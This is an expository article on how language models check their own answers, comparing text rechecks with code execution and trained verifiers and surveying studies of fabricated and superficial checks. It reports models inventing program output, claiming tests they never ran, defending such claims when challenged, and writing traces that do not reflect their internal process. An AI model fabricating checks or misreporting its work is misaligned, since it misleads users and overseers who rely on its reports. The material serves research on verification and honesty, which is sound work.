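# Grounding a language model's self-checks in code execution and trained verifiers

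## What makes a model's check of its own answer real?

Self-verification is a language model's attempt to check whether its own answer, or a step in its reasoning, is correct. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often include remarks like "let me verify this" or "I tested the code and it works" when they answer questions about mathematics, science and programming. Sometimes the model has done a real test, but sometimes it has done none, or one that the answer could not have failed. The wording is much the same in all these cases, so a reader cannot tell from the remark alone how much to trust it.

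Researchers have tried to make a model's self-checks more reliable by running programs, using symbolic solvers and proof assistants (software that works through logical constraints or formal proofs), training separate models to judge answers, and rewarding a model during training for judging itself accurately. These techniques differ in which part of a check the model no longer controls.

### Traces, tools and verifiers

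A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. According to *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), the model uses this text to split a problem into smaller ones, and draws on its earlier lines while writing the next. Much self-verification happens inside the trace, but nothing guarantees that the trace records how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the traces of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with the activity inside their networks. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from that activity well before a monitor could find it in the text, while the model went on writing out its deliberation. Traces are still informative, because backtracking and "aha" remarks occurred almost exclusively in responses where the internal signals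 also shifted sharply. A line such as "wait, that is wrong" is therefore some evidence about the model, but it does not show that a program ran.

A *tool call* is a request, in a fixed format, for other software to perform a task such as looking up the weather, searching a database or running a program. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a question and a list of available tools. The model replies with a call, such as a weather function with "Paris" as its argument. The application executes the code, then sends the output back, and the model writes its answer to the user. The *harness*, rather than the model, executes the code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. A harness can also keep a transcript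 of every call and output, which makes it possible to tell a tool's actual output from text in which the model only mentions one.

A *verifier* is a program or a model that judges whether an answer, a step or a proof is correct. The simplest verifiers compare the model's final answer with a *reference answer*, a correct answer stored in advance. Others are trained models that score either a whole solution (outcome verifiers) or each step (process verifiers).

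Automatic comparison with a reference answer also enables a training method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts many problems, a program tests each attempt and assigns a reward, and training makes the rewarded kinds of response more likely. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic form, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. This reward does not depend on the trace, so an invented check and a careful one receive the same reward if the final answer is right. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained this way can learn to produce correct answers without learning to find flaws in their own reasoning, a weakness they call "superficial self-reflection".

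### A wrong count and its confirmations

Suppose a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both, so the correct answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Suppose the model omits the subtraction and answers 53.

A *fabricated check* is one that a model reports but did not carry out. For example, a model asked whether it is sure of an answer might write "I ran a script and got 53" when no script ran. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, collected cases by having models answer textbook problems with code and then running the code themselves. One response from ClimateGPT-70B, a model adapted to climate questions, printed two Python sessions that agreed on the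 value 0.05, as if one confirmed the other. When run, the model's program returned 0.2333, and the correct value was 1.29. Invented output can also be very close to the real output. Qwen-3.6-27B presented nine values as its code's output, and the researchers could tell they were invented only because the real output differed in the seventh digit.

If a model claims that a script returned 47 but ran no script, it has fabricated the check, even if 47 is the right answer. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real conversations, separates invented program "output" from replies that give the value of a short piece of code without stating how the model arrived at it. The second kind of reply may mislead the user about how the model got the value, but it isn't fabrication because it makes no false claim about that.

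*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compares the responses of agents, which are models that work through tools, with the log of their tool calls. It classes a response as fabricated if it asserts values or a successful action although no call executed, or if it claims a change to stored data that never succeeded. Gurram attributes the cases without any executed call largely to the harness, which allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. When a model did this, the harness accepted the answer and ended the episode without running the call. "Fabricated" therefore means only that the response doesn't match the log, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

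The model might instead write "33 + 20 = 53, confirmed." It did go over the sum again, and the sum is right, but the second pass leaves out the same subtraction as the first, so it could not expose the error. A *superficial check* is a check in text that restates the earlier reasoning and so would not expose its mistakes.

Liu and colleagues print a real example of a self-check that fails to catch an error. The problem is to find the least positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A model answers 222, then checks the answer by noting that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6. Those facts make 222 a multiple of 6, but a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. The check misses that requirement, as the original solution did.

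A check that changes nothing is not necessarily superficial. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rechecks in reasoning traces into corrective ones, which find an error and lead to a repair, and confirmatory ones, which leave the result as it was. Even a thorough recheck is confirmatory if the step was already correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) mentions "fake" verification alongside redundant verification, but the two should be kept separate, because a redundant check, unlike a superficial one, could have caught an error if there had been one.

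Whatever method a model uses to check its answer, the check is real only if the particular error in the answer would have changed its result. *S²R* (2025), a paper on training models to check and correct themselves, reports that existing models mostly verify by solving the problem again and comparing the answers. It recommends "confirmative verification", in which the model examines the answer from a new angle without re-solving. Both methods can miss the error in the count of 53. Solving the problem again the same way gives 53 again, and a confirmation that avoids re-solving may amount to "the sum is right".

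In an *executed check*, software outside the model runs the test, and the model reads the output but does not write it. To check the count, the model could send the harness a short program that goes through the integers one by one.

A genuine check that reaches a wrong verdict is different from all of these. For example, the model, still in plain text, might check its count by counting the integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5. Every block of 15 contains 8 of them, which gives 48 up to 90, and 91, 92, 94, 97 and 98 bring the total to 53. By coincidence, this is the number the model gave, so it concludes that the two methods agree. The model did carry out the check, using a new method and correct arithmetic, but it compared its answer with the complement instead of with 100 − 53 = 47. This is an ordinary mistake, and it needs a different remedy than an invented script does.

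### The five parts of a check

A check has five parts: the property tested, the running of the test, the result, the verdict drawn from it, and the report to the user. Each part relies either on the model's own claims or on something outside the model, and a single check can mix the two.

| Part | "I ran a script and got 53" | "33 + 20 = 53, confirmed" | A program that the harness runs |
|---|---|---|---|
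| Property tested | None; the model implies one | Whether 33 + 20 is 53; the model's choice | Usually the model's choice, but open to inspection in the code |
| Running of the test | Did not happen | The model, in text | The harness |
| Result returned | The model's invention | The model's text | The harness |
| Verdict | The model | The model | Usually the model, from the returned output |
| Report to the user | The model | The model | The model |

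Execution thus moves two of the five parts, the running and the result, outside the model. A fabricated check lacks these two, and a transcript can show whether they took place. The other three need more attention than they usually get.

The errors a check can find depend on the property it tests. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists several kinds of check and the failures they catch. Rebuilding the equation from the question can reveal a missing operation, checking unit and scale can reveal an answer in hours where the question wanted minutes, and solving by an independent route can reveal a plausible but wrong line of reasoning. A scale check of the count passes 53, since it is a whole number between 0 and 100, but rebuilding the equation has a fair chance of recovering the lost subtraction. The paper notes that a symbolic checker or a program could do the equation check for many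 mathematical problems, and part of the unit check. In its own experiments, the model does all the checks in prose.

When a model hands a check to an outside program to run, the model still chooses which property to test. If it has misread the question, it can write the same misreading into the test. The check then passes because of a *shared error*, a mistake present in both the answer and the check. Even a good check may cover only part of the question. In the example from Liu and colleagues, a model with additional training in self-verification answers 2220 and correctly confirms that it is a multiple of 30. It then says 2220 is the least such number, which the check never tested, though the answer happens to be right. The choice of property is independent of the model only if someone else makes it beforehand, as a user does by supplying a set of tests.

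The complement count produced a sound result, but the model reached the wrong verdict from it. With a reference answer, the model would not have to reach a verdict itself, because a fixed rule would decide whether the answers match. Outside training and testing, though, a user who had the reference answer would have no reason to ask the model.

The model's report comes last and is usually the only part the user sees. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes with "Your flight has been booked", when the task has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. A report can also misname a procedure that the model did carry out. Ran and colleagues set a pollution problem that explicitly required the Turner dispersion coefficients, a standard set. Strong models, including GPT-5.5, wrote "Turner" but calculated with the Briggs coefficients. The calculations were real, but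 a reader who trusted the label would wrongly believe that the model had met the requirement.

### Three different measures

Studies of self-verification report at least three quantities, which can vary independently. *Answer accuracy* is the share of final answers that are correct. *Verdict accuracy* is the share of the model's judgements about whether an answer is right that are correct. The *rate of fabricated checks* is the share of responses or reported checks in which the claimed check did not take place. Measuring it requires a log, or at least a rerun of the code. If a model correctly answers 47 but falsely adds that a script returned 47, its answer and verdict are both correct, but it has fabricated a check. A model that wrongly answers 53 and confirms it by counting the complement gets both the answer and the verdict wrong, although it did carry out the check it reported.

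A model can invent a check and still answer correctly. Ran and colleagues re-examined AtmosSci-Bench, a multiple-choice test in atmospheric science, and found a question about water soaking into soil on which a model wrote code and made up its output. The first made-up value was 3.87, but the code had the formula reversed and would have given about 4.63. The test scored the response as correct because the made-up values matched the correct option.

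In another case from their benchmark, ClimateGPT-70B wrote a program that returned the right value, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and then appended a session in which an imaginary grading module approved 1.5 × 10⁶. The response passed because the benchmark scores only what the program returns. That is a sensible way to measure calculation, but the score doesn't reflect the fabrication. The clearest fabrications in this study number only ten. All came from smaller models and were found by searching for telltale wording, so they prove that the combination exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

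Answer accuracy can also hide whether a model is honest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) looks at cases where a tool returns nothing usable and the model can either admit this or make up a value. Existing evaluations of tool use do not distinguish the two responses, since neither contains the value the user wanted.

The problem gets worse when the stored references are poor. In the benchmark that Gurram examined, many references only described the task ("Event deleted") and gave no value to compare against. Three human annotators who saw those descriptions agreed closely with one another, but their majority passed eight traces in which the agent had executed no tool and only described a plausible result. Gurram replaced the references with a validator that checks the calls executed, their parameters, the resulting state and the values reported. On the same 306 traces, Gemini-2.0-Flash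 scored 63.4% under a crude word match and 5.6% under the validator. The validator also fails real calls with wrong parameters, so the gap is not a rate of fabrication, but it suggests how much comparing final answers can miss.

A model can also become much better at judging its own solutions while barely improving at solving problems. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with rewards for correct answers alone and once with additional rewards for judging its own solutions correctly. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the additional rewards raised verdict accuracy from 46.6% to 69.2% and answer accuracy from 41.7% to 42.9%.

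High accuracy in judging answers can be misleading when nearly all the answers are wrong. The smallest model given the additional training, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 2.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and judged 85.0% of its attempts correctly. A rule that called every attempt wrong would have been right about 97% of the time. The model made these judgements in text alone, without calling any tools, so neither figure can be used to tell whether a model that claims to have run a program actually ran it.

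## How often do models invent or merely perform their checks?

No study gives a general rate at which language models fabricate checks. Some counts come from deliberate attempts to provoke fabrication and others from ordinary chat logs, so averaging them would mean little. Superficial checks are even harder to count, because a recheck that agrees with the earlier step looks much the same whether or not it could have found a mistake.

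### Claims to have run code

Fabrication is easiest to identify when the model has no tools, because any claim to have run a program is then false, so no log is needed to disprove it.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 under these conditions in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). Among more than 1,000 conversations, it found 71 in which the model claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* quotes the lab's conclusion that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends the inventions at length when a user challenges them. The 71 transcripts are at most about 7% of the conversations, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because Transluce was looking for such behaviour. It also covers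 only one kind of false claim, and o3 is now several generations old.

The study of user misconceptions found the same behaviour in conversations that were not designed to provoke it. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. The site's published code shows that the models could not open web pages, receive files or run programs. The researchers took 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, used language models to pick out candidates, and read 754 of them by hand. In 450 of these, the user seemed to expect something the assistant could not do, and in 84 of those 450, the user asked it to run code or to give the literal output of a run.

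The assistant explicitly admitted to lacking an ability in 30 of the 84 conversations (35.7%). The other 54 cannot all be counted as fabrications, because in some conversations the assistant hedged, and in others it worked out the likely output by reading the code, without claiming to have run anything. The researchers also found the admissions by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses indirect ones. They give examples of fabricated outputs but do not count them, so the study shows that fabrication occurred in normal use but not how often.

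The assistant admitted its limits far more often when users asked for pictures, sound or other non-text output (62.9%) than when they expected it to read a web page (25.3%). The researchers suggest that a text-only assistant can easily pretend to have read a page but has trouble pretending to have drawn a picture. If that is right, code execution should also be easy to fake, since its output is usually text. The comparison is rough because the researchers left out users who asked for a plot and seemed content with a script that would draw one, which raises the share of refusals among the remaining picture requests.

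Invented outputs can be convincing. In one case, a user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The assistant wrote a Python script and printed an invented "Output" block below it with two combinations: 30, 105, 248 and 6, and 248, 101, 26 and 14. Both add up to 389, so a reader who checked only the sums would have accepted them, but neither 6 nor 14 was on the user's list.

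Another user told the assistant to test its code before submitting it, if it could. The assistant falsely claimed that the code had been "tested against another website to ensure functionality".

Asking a model how it got a result doesn't reliably reveal whether it ran a check. In a chess-style game, one user had the assistant call a random function to choose moves, and it reported the numbers the function had "returned". When the user pressed it several turns later, the assistant admitted that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". Pressing the assistant had the opposite effect in another user's conversation. It first declined to decode a message, but when the user insisted, it claimed it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment".

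The most relevant test of more recent models, for "missing-context hallucinations", is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to secondhand reports, the test used 500 prompts that call for a tool the model does not have, and the share of honest responses was 87% for Mythos 5, 95% for Opus 4.8, 89% for Opus 4.7 and 85% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reportedly chose the prompts because an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had failed them.

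Because the set contains only prompts that Opus 4.6 failed, it is much harder than ordinary requests, so a 13% failure rate for Mythos 5 would not mean that it invents tool results in 13% of everyday cases. The selection also makes the newer models look better in comparison with Opus 4.6. Some of Opus 4.6's failures will have been bad luck, so it would probably do better on a second attempt, and the set leaves out prompts that it handled well but a later model would fail. The comparison among the four later models is fairer, and the newest one does not come first. On 500 prompts, the gap between 95% and 87% is 40 responses, too many to put down to chance, while the gap between 87% and 85% could easily be noise.

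These rates would measure honesty about missing tools in general, which is broader than fabricated checks because the missing tool might be for searching or reading files. The June card also lists cases in which Claude claimed to have run tests when it had not, but they come from software work in which it had tools available.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists five honesty tests in its table of contents, none about missing context. Its summary reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These cases concern what the model tells the user and don't show how often it invents a check.

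### Rechecks that leave the result unchanged

When a model rechecks a step in its reasoning trace, it usually writes out some kind of check, so the question is whether that check could have exposed an error. Long and colleagues provide the largest count of such rechecks. They collected traces from four open reasoning models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on four sets of mathematics problems. They split each trace into steps at the line breaks and asked GPT-5 to pick out the reflective steps, which explicitly refer to the model's own reasoning with phrases such as "let me reconsider". Reflective steps often made up at least a third of the trace.

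GPT-5 then used the surrounding lines to classify each reflective step as a "rethink", which proposed a new approach, or a "recheck", which tested an earlier result. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result, and the rest corrected it.

The 85–95% of rechecks in the second group include both sound checks of correct steps and superficial checks of incorrect ones, so the figure does not measure how many rechecks were a waste of time, although the researchers largely read it that way. Their instructions to GPT-5 count a recheck as corrective only if the earlier result was wrong and the recheck both reveals the error and replaces it with a correct result. GPT-5 had to put every other recheck in the second group, including those that tested the wrong thing, missed a real error or reaffirmed a wrong result. Separating the sound checks from the superficial ones would require a count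 of how many wrong steps the models rechecked and how many of those errors they caught, which the study does not report.

A human expert labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps using the same categories and found 54 corrective rechecks and 428 confirmatory ones. About 11% of the rechecks were therefore corrective, almost exactly the same share as in GPT-5's labels for those steps. This agreement is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the categories as intended, but it doesn't separate the two groups that the categories combine.

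The share also depends on which rechecks the researchers look at. For a later experiment, they collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, and about 30% of these had found or corrected an error. The models also took reflective steps most often on MATH500, whose problems are easier than those of the AIME competition, rather than where mistakes were most likely.

### Checking only the most obvious requirement

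A model can check an answer against the evidence and still miss an error if it checks only one of several conditions that must hold. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this "salient-constraint checking" in *When Verification Fails*. Suppose the claim is that a drug lowered blood pressure and that the effect was greater at the higher dose. A model that takes this shortcut looks for the most prominent part, finds a sentence confirming that blood pressure fell, and accepts the whole claim.

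Existing tests of claim checking can't detect this shortcut, because their false claims usually contain one obvious error, such as a changed number. A model can correctly reject these claims by checking only the most prominent part. Liu, Rao and colleagues therefore wrote false claims whose most prominent part was true and whose error was elsewhere. Finding the error usually required combining several pieces of the evidence.

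Eight commercial models judged claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, with around 200 claims of each type per subject. In all three subjects, every model rejected the new false claims less often than the conventional ones. On clinical trials, GPT-5.4 correctly rejected 94.1% of the conventional false claims and 88.7% of the new ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% and 60.6%. These figures measure how accurately the models judged other people's claims when they were given the evidence.

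Two further experiments suggest why. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help, but telling them what those facts implied together brought their scores on trials and tables close to perfect. The models thus had more trouble combining the evidence than finding it. The researchers also told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every part of a claim and accept the claim only if all the parts had support. It caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones.

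A small additional test applied the idea to self-verification. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that does not produce long reasoning traces, checked its own answers to 200 AIME problems and 200 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. A stronger model judged GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and reasons. A rejection counted as valid only if the answer was wrong and the explanation identified the actual error.

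Only about a quarter of the correct rejections met that standard (25.6% on AIME and 25.3% on GPQA). In the other cases, GPT-4o-mini was right that its answer was wrong, but its explanation did not locate the mistake. Verdict accuracy alone would count all of the rejections as successes. Telling the model to insist on support for every requirement raised the shares slightly, to 29.0% and 27.3%, and a more lenient instruction lowered them.

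Salient-constraint checking could explain these failures, since the test's results changed with the instructions in the same direction as on the scientific claims. But the test does not establish that it caused them, because nobody recorded which requirements GPT-4o-mini examined in each answer. A clearer example is the multiple-of-30 problem described earlier, in which the model's check left out one requirement.

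### Does another look help without new information?

When a model rechecks its answer in free text, it uses the same training, the same question and the text already in its context. It gets no outside evidence, as it would from running a program. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether a model could improve its answers under these conditions. They asked it a question, asked it to review its response, and then asked the question again with the review in context.

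On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-checking and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7% over two rounds. The drop was much larger on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where one round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards one of them.

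These results concern answer accuracy, but they follow from poor verdicts. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

When a strong model reviews its answers, it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. GPT-4 initially got 191 of 200 sampled GSM8K problems right and 9 wrong. If its review spoiled one right answer in twenty, it would lose about ten, more than it could gain by correcting all nine errors. To break even, it would have to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

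This also explains why earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the reference answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so the model didn't have to judge this itself, which it did badly. The model could then never change a correct answer to a wrong one, so *d* was zero and accuracy could not fall. Under this setup, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K.

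Huang and colleagues argue that a model's first response to a well-written question should already be close to its best. They say that asking the model to review its answer adds nothing useful for solving the problem and may draw it away from a good answer. The argument is persuasive for the models they tested, but it goes too far if it means that a model can gain nothing without outside information, because a second attempt adds computation and may avoid a mistake the first happened to make.

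In one experiment, an older version of GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K problem nine times, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. Having copies of the model criticise one another, also with nine responses in total, gave only 83.0%. Separate attempts tend to make different mistakes, so voting removes some of them, whereas a model that rereads its own answer is more likely to repeat the original mistake.

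The results from 2023 may not apply to reasoning models trained since, which recheck their work without being asked, usually before they reach a final answer. Long and colleagues' main experiment offers a partial test of this. A small classifier detected the start of each recheck as the model wrote its trace. The software then inserted a sentence, in the model's own voice, stating that the result needed no further checking. It did not interrupt rethinks, in which the model tried a new approach.

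Trying to suppress every free-text recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and made the traces 11–13% shorter. The rechecks therefore helped on balance, whereas the prompted reviews of 2023 had done harm. The benefit of rechecking may be somewhat larger than these figures, because the inserted sentence did not always stop the recheck and the software paused detection for three steps after each intervention.

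Most of the benefit seems to come from a minority of the rechecks. In another version of the experiment, the software compared each new recheck with the 30 most similar ones in its collection and suppressed it only if more than 80% of those had changed nothing. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two of the models and fell by 0.9 for the third, and traces were around 8–9% shorter. This suggests that the models could drop many of their rechecks with little loss of accuracy. It is not good evidence that fewer rechecks make a model more accurate, because half a point is only about a dozen answers out of 2,294, many of which were repeated attempts at the same problems.

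Long and colleagues also reprint a result from *First Try Matters*, a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues. Cutting off the model's trace as soon as it produced a first candidate answer lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.8 points. Reconsidering an answer evidently has some value for these models too, but the cutoff removes new approaches as well as rechecks, so the loss cannot be attributed to either one.

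The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is thus too strong for newer models, at least in mathematics. But these experiments use only models that are small by current standards, and they measure answer accuracy, which cannot show how many of the remaining rechecks were superficial. They also compare a trace containing rechecks with a shorter one. Huang and colleagues insisted that methods be compared using the same amount of computation. For reasoning models, that would mean using the words saved by omitting rechecks to attempt the problem again from scratch.

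## What does running a program add to a check?

When a model rechecks an answer in text, the earlier answer can influence everything it writes. When it runs Python code instead, the interpreter receives only the code. The earlier answer can't affect the output unless the model wrote that answer, or the mistake behind it, into the program.

### From program to verdict

An executed check starts when the model writes a program and sends it to the harness as a tool call. For the count of integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, the program can be very short:

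```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 101):
    if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The loop adds one to the count for each integer divisible by 3 or 5. It reaches each integer only once, so it counts 15 once, even though 15 is a multiple of both.

The harness runs the program and puts the output, 47, into the model's context. The model now has two different numbers, and it can keep its answer, revise it or test further.

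The mismatch shows that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but not which. If the model had written `range(1, 100)`, which stops at 99 in Python, the program would have missed 100 and returned 46. Both numbers would then have been wrong, though the model would still have had a reason to look again. A useful next step is to print the integers divisible by both 3 and 5, which are the six numbers counted twice in the answer of 53.

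The model no longer runs the test or produces the result, but it still controls the other three parts of the check. A program that only added 33 and 20 would have repeated the mistake and returned 53. Even after reading 47, the model could keep 53 as its answer.

### Running code and predicting its output

A model can also read a program and work out what it would return without running it. For the counting program, this would take 100 steps, and at each step the model might write what the program should do instead of what it does.

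In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict the output of faulty programs. Their "counterfeits" are incorrect programs, written by a model, that pass a weak test. For one set of problems, that meant passing at least 10% of the test cases. The researchers gave each model a short program and an input, without the task description, and asked for the output. They avoided inputs that required complicated arithmetic.

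The models predicted the faulty program's output much more accurately on inputs it handled correctly than on inputs it got wrong. When the program was wrong, every model except GPT-4 frequently gave the output a correct program would have produced, sometimes more often than the actual output.

GPT-4 made this mistake less often, but one of its errors is a clear example. A function called `correct_bracketing` was meant to test whether the brackets in a text match, but its first lines wrongly returned False for any text that contained a closing bracket, including "()". GPT-4 noticed the closing bracket in "()" but wrote that the condition did not apply because the bracket came after an opening one, an exception that is not in the code. It had relied on what the function was evidently meant to do. An interpreter would have applied the condition as written.

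A model that has already answered 53 may be similarly biased towards that answer when it works through its counting program in text. Gu and colleagues did not test this, but the models they studied leaned towards the intended output even without an earlier answer or a task description to influence them.

Gu and colleagues also asked models to judge whether programs were correct, using a set in which half were. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to call programs correct. GPT-4 reached about 80% without that bias. In one failure, it noticed that a program for counting consonants ignored capital letters, but still judged the program correct because it assumed capitals would not matter. The program failed one of the examples printed in the task, so running that example would have shown the error.

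Execution also helps with repair, because it can show where a program goes wrong. When Gu and colleagues told models only that a program was incorrect, the models were usually less likely to fix it than to write a correct program from scratch. In earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite, many models were more likely to succeed by repairing a program than by starting over when they were told which test had failed.

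These experiments measure the accuracy of predictions, verdicts and repairs. They do not count fabricated checks, and the prediction task could not have revealed any because the researchers asked for predictions. The models are also old, and GPT-4's lead suggests that later models predict even better. Better predictions would be more useful to the model, but a reader would find them no easier to tell from the output of a real run, as the near-perfect output invented by Qwen-3.6-27B shows.

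### Code-based self-verification

Researchers first used outside software to calculate answers, and only later to check them. GSM8K, published in 2021, marks the arithmetic in its solutions so that a calculator can do it. In *PAL* (2023), Gao and colleagues had the model translate the whole problem into a Python program, whose output became the answer. In *CRITIC* (2023), Gou and colleagues had the model use output from outside tools to criticise and revise its own work.

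OpenAI's GPT-4 Code Interpreter, also from 2023, could write code, read its output and continue reasoning before writing more. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-Based Self-Verification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the model's success in mathematics came from this ability and whether it could use code to check its answers. They point out that *PAL*-style programs often crashed or gave wrong answers, and that the method had no step for catching these failures.

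The researchers first varied how much code the model could use on MATH, a set of competition problems. Allowing one block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over allowing none. Accuracy rose again when the model could use code freely. It then wrote short pieces of code between reasoning steps, which let it repair code that had failed and reconsider steps that had led to implausible output.

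Zhou and colleagues call this repair process self-debugging, and note that it does not test the reasoning or the final answer. If a program runs without errors and prints a plausible number, the model gets no signal that the answer may be wrong. Their method, code-based self-verification, therefore adds "please verify your answer using code interpreter" to the prompt. The prompt includes no worked examples and does not specify what the program should test.

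The check ends in one of three verdicts. After "True", the model gives its answer. After "False", it works out a new solution and checks again. If it finds no effective way to verify the answer, the verdict is "Uncertain" and it gives the answer anyway. In practice, the model sometimes stopped after a "False" without checking again.

The verdicts also serve as weights when the model solves a problem several times. In ordinary majority voting, each solution gives one vote to its answer. Zhou and colleagues instead score an answer *a* by

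score(*a*) = *w*ₜ*n*ₜ + *w*ᵤ*n*ᵤ + *w*ₓ*n*ₓ,

where *n*ₜ, *n*ᵤ and *n*ₓ are the numbers of solutions that give the answer *a* with the verdicts True, Uncertain and False. The weights normally decrease in that order.

Suppose the model solves the counting problem five times. Two solutions give 47 and end in True, while three give 53, one ending in Uncertain and two in False. Ordinary voting picks 53 by three votes to two. If True votes instead count as 1, Uncertain as 0.5 and False as 0.2 (values chosen here for illustration), then 47 wins by 2 to 0.9.

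The table gives the accuracy of final answers on MATH at each stage.

| Method | Correct answers on MATH |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without code | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% |
| The same, told to check its answer in text | 69.3% |
| The same, told to check its answer with code | 73.5% |
| The same, with code checks and a weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.3% |

Using code to solve the problems gives by far the largest gain, 27.5 points. The size of that gain depends on the baseline, since GPT-4 without code reached 50.4% when prompted to reason step by step. Checking a solution by running code adds 3.9 points to the accuracy of a single solution.

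Voting adds another 10.8 points, but the verdicts don't account for all of that gain. Voting over several solutions usually helps even without verdicts, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. But Zhou and colleagues found that weighted voting beat ordinary voting for every number of solutions they tried, as long as True had the highest weight. When they gave False the highest weight, weighted voting did worse than ordinary voting, so the verdicts evidently carried information.

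The comparison between checking in text and checking with code is the most informative part of the experiment, because the model could use code to solve the problems in both cases and only the check differed. Checking in text lowered accuracy in four of the seven subjects and by 0.4 points overall, while checking with code raised accuracy in all seven. The difference may be smaller for newer reasoning models, because Long and colleagues found that these models benefit somewhat from rechecking their work in text.

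The gains also varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 85.6% in number theory, where a program can often test a claim by trying many integers, but only from 53.4% to 54.0% in geometry. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry problems often require understanding images as well as text.

When the final verdict was True, the answer was correct 95.9% of the time, compared with about 74% for all solutions. Part of this difference is probably because easy problems are easier both to solve and to verify. False was a weaker signal, since the reported figures imply that about a fifth of the correct answers were marked False, leaving out the uncertain cases. The model may have repaired some of these answers without rechecking them, so the verdict applied to the earlier version.

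Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers and verdicts but did not count fabricated checks, which would have required matching each claimed verification with the code that the model ran for it. They did record how often the model ran code. The model ran code more often when given the verification prompt, so it was not merely adding the word "True" to its usual solutions.

### Using programs to filter votes

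A method can also let software, rather than the model, decide whether a solution passes. *Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) does this with a framework called PROVE. A model writes 16 plans and solutions for a problem in ordinary language. A language model then translates each one into a Python program, and software runs the program and compares its output with the answer in the written solution. If they differ, PROVE excludes the solution from the vote on the final answer. If no solution passes, PROVE counts all 16.

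This filter is good at catching calculation errors. Suppose a written solution has the right plan, 33 + 20 − 6, but gives the result as 46. A program that faithfully translates the solution returns 47, so the filter rejects the solution. But the program follows the same plan as the solution, so a plan that leaves out the subtraction passes.

Toh and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on eight sets of math problems. PROVE matched or beat the best ordinary vote in every case. On GSM8K, it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 41.3% to 59.5% and Mistral-7B's from 78.5% to 83.2%, while the strongest models gained less than a percentage point. Toh and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more because they make more of the errors that the filter can remove, such as miscalculations.

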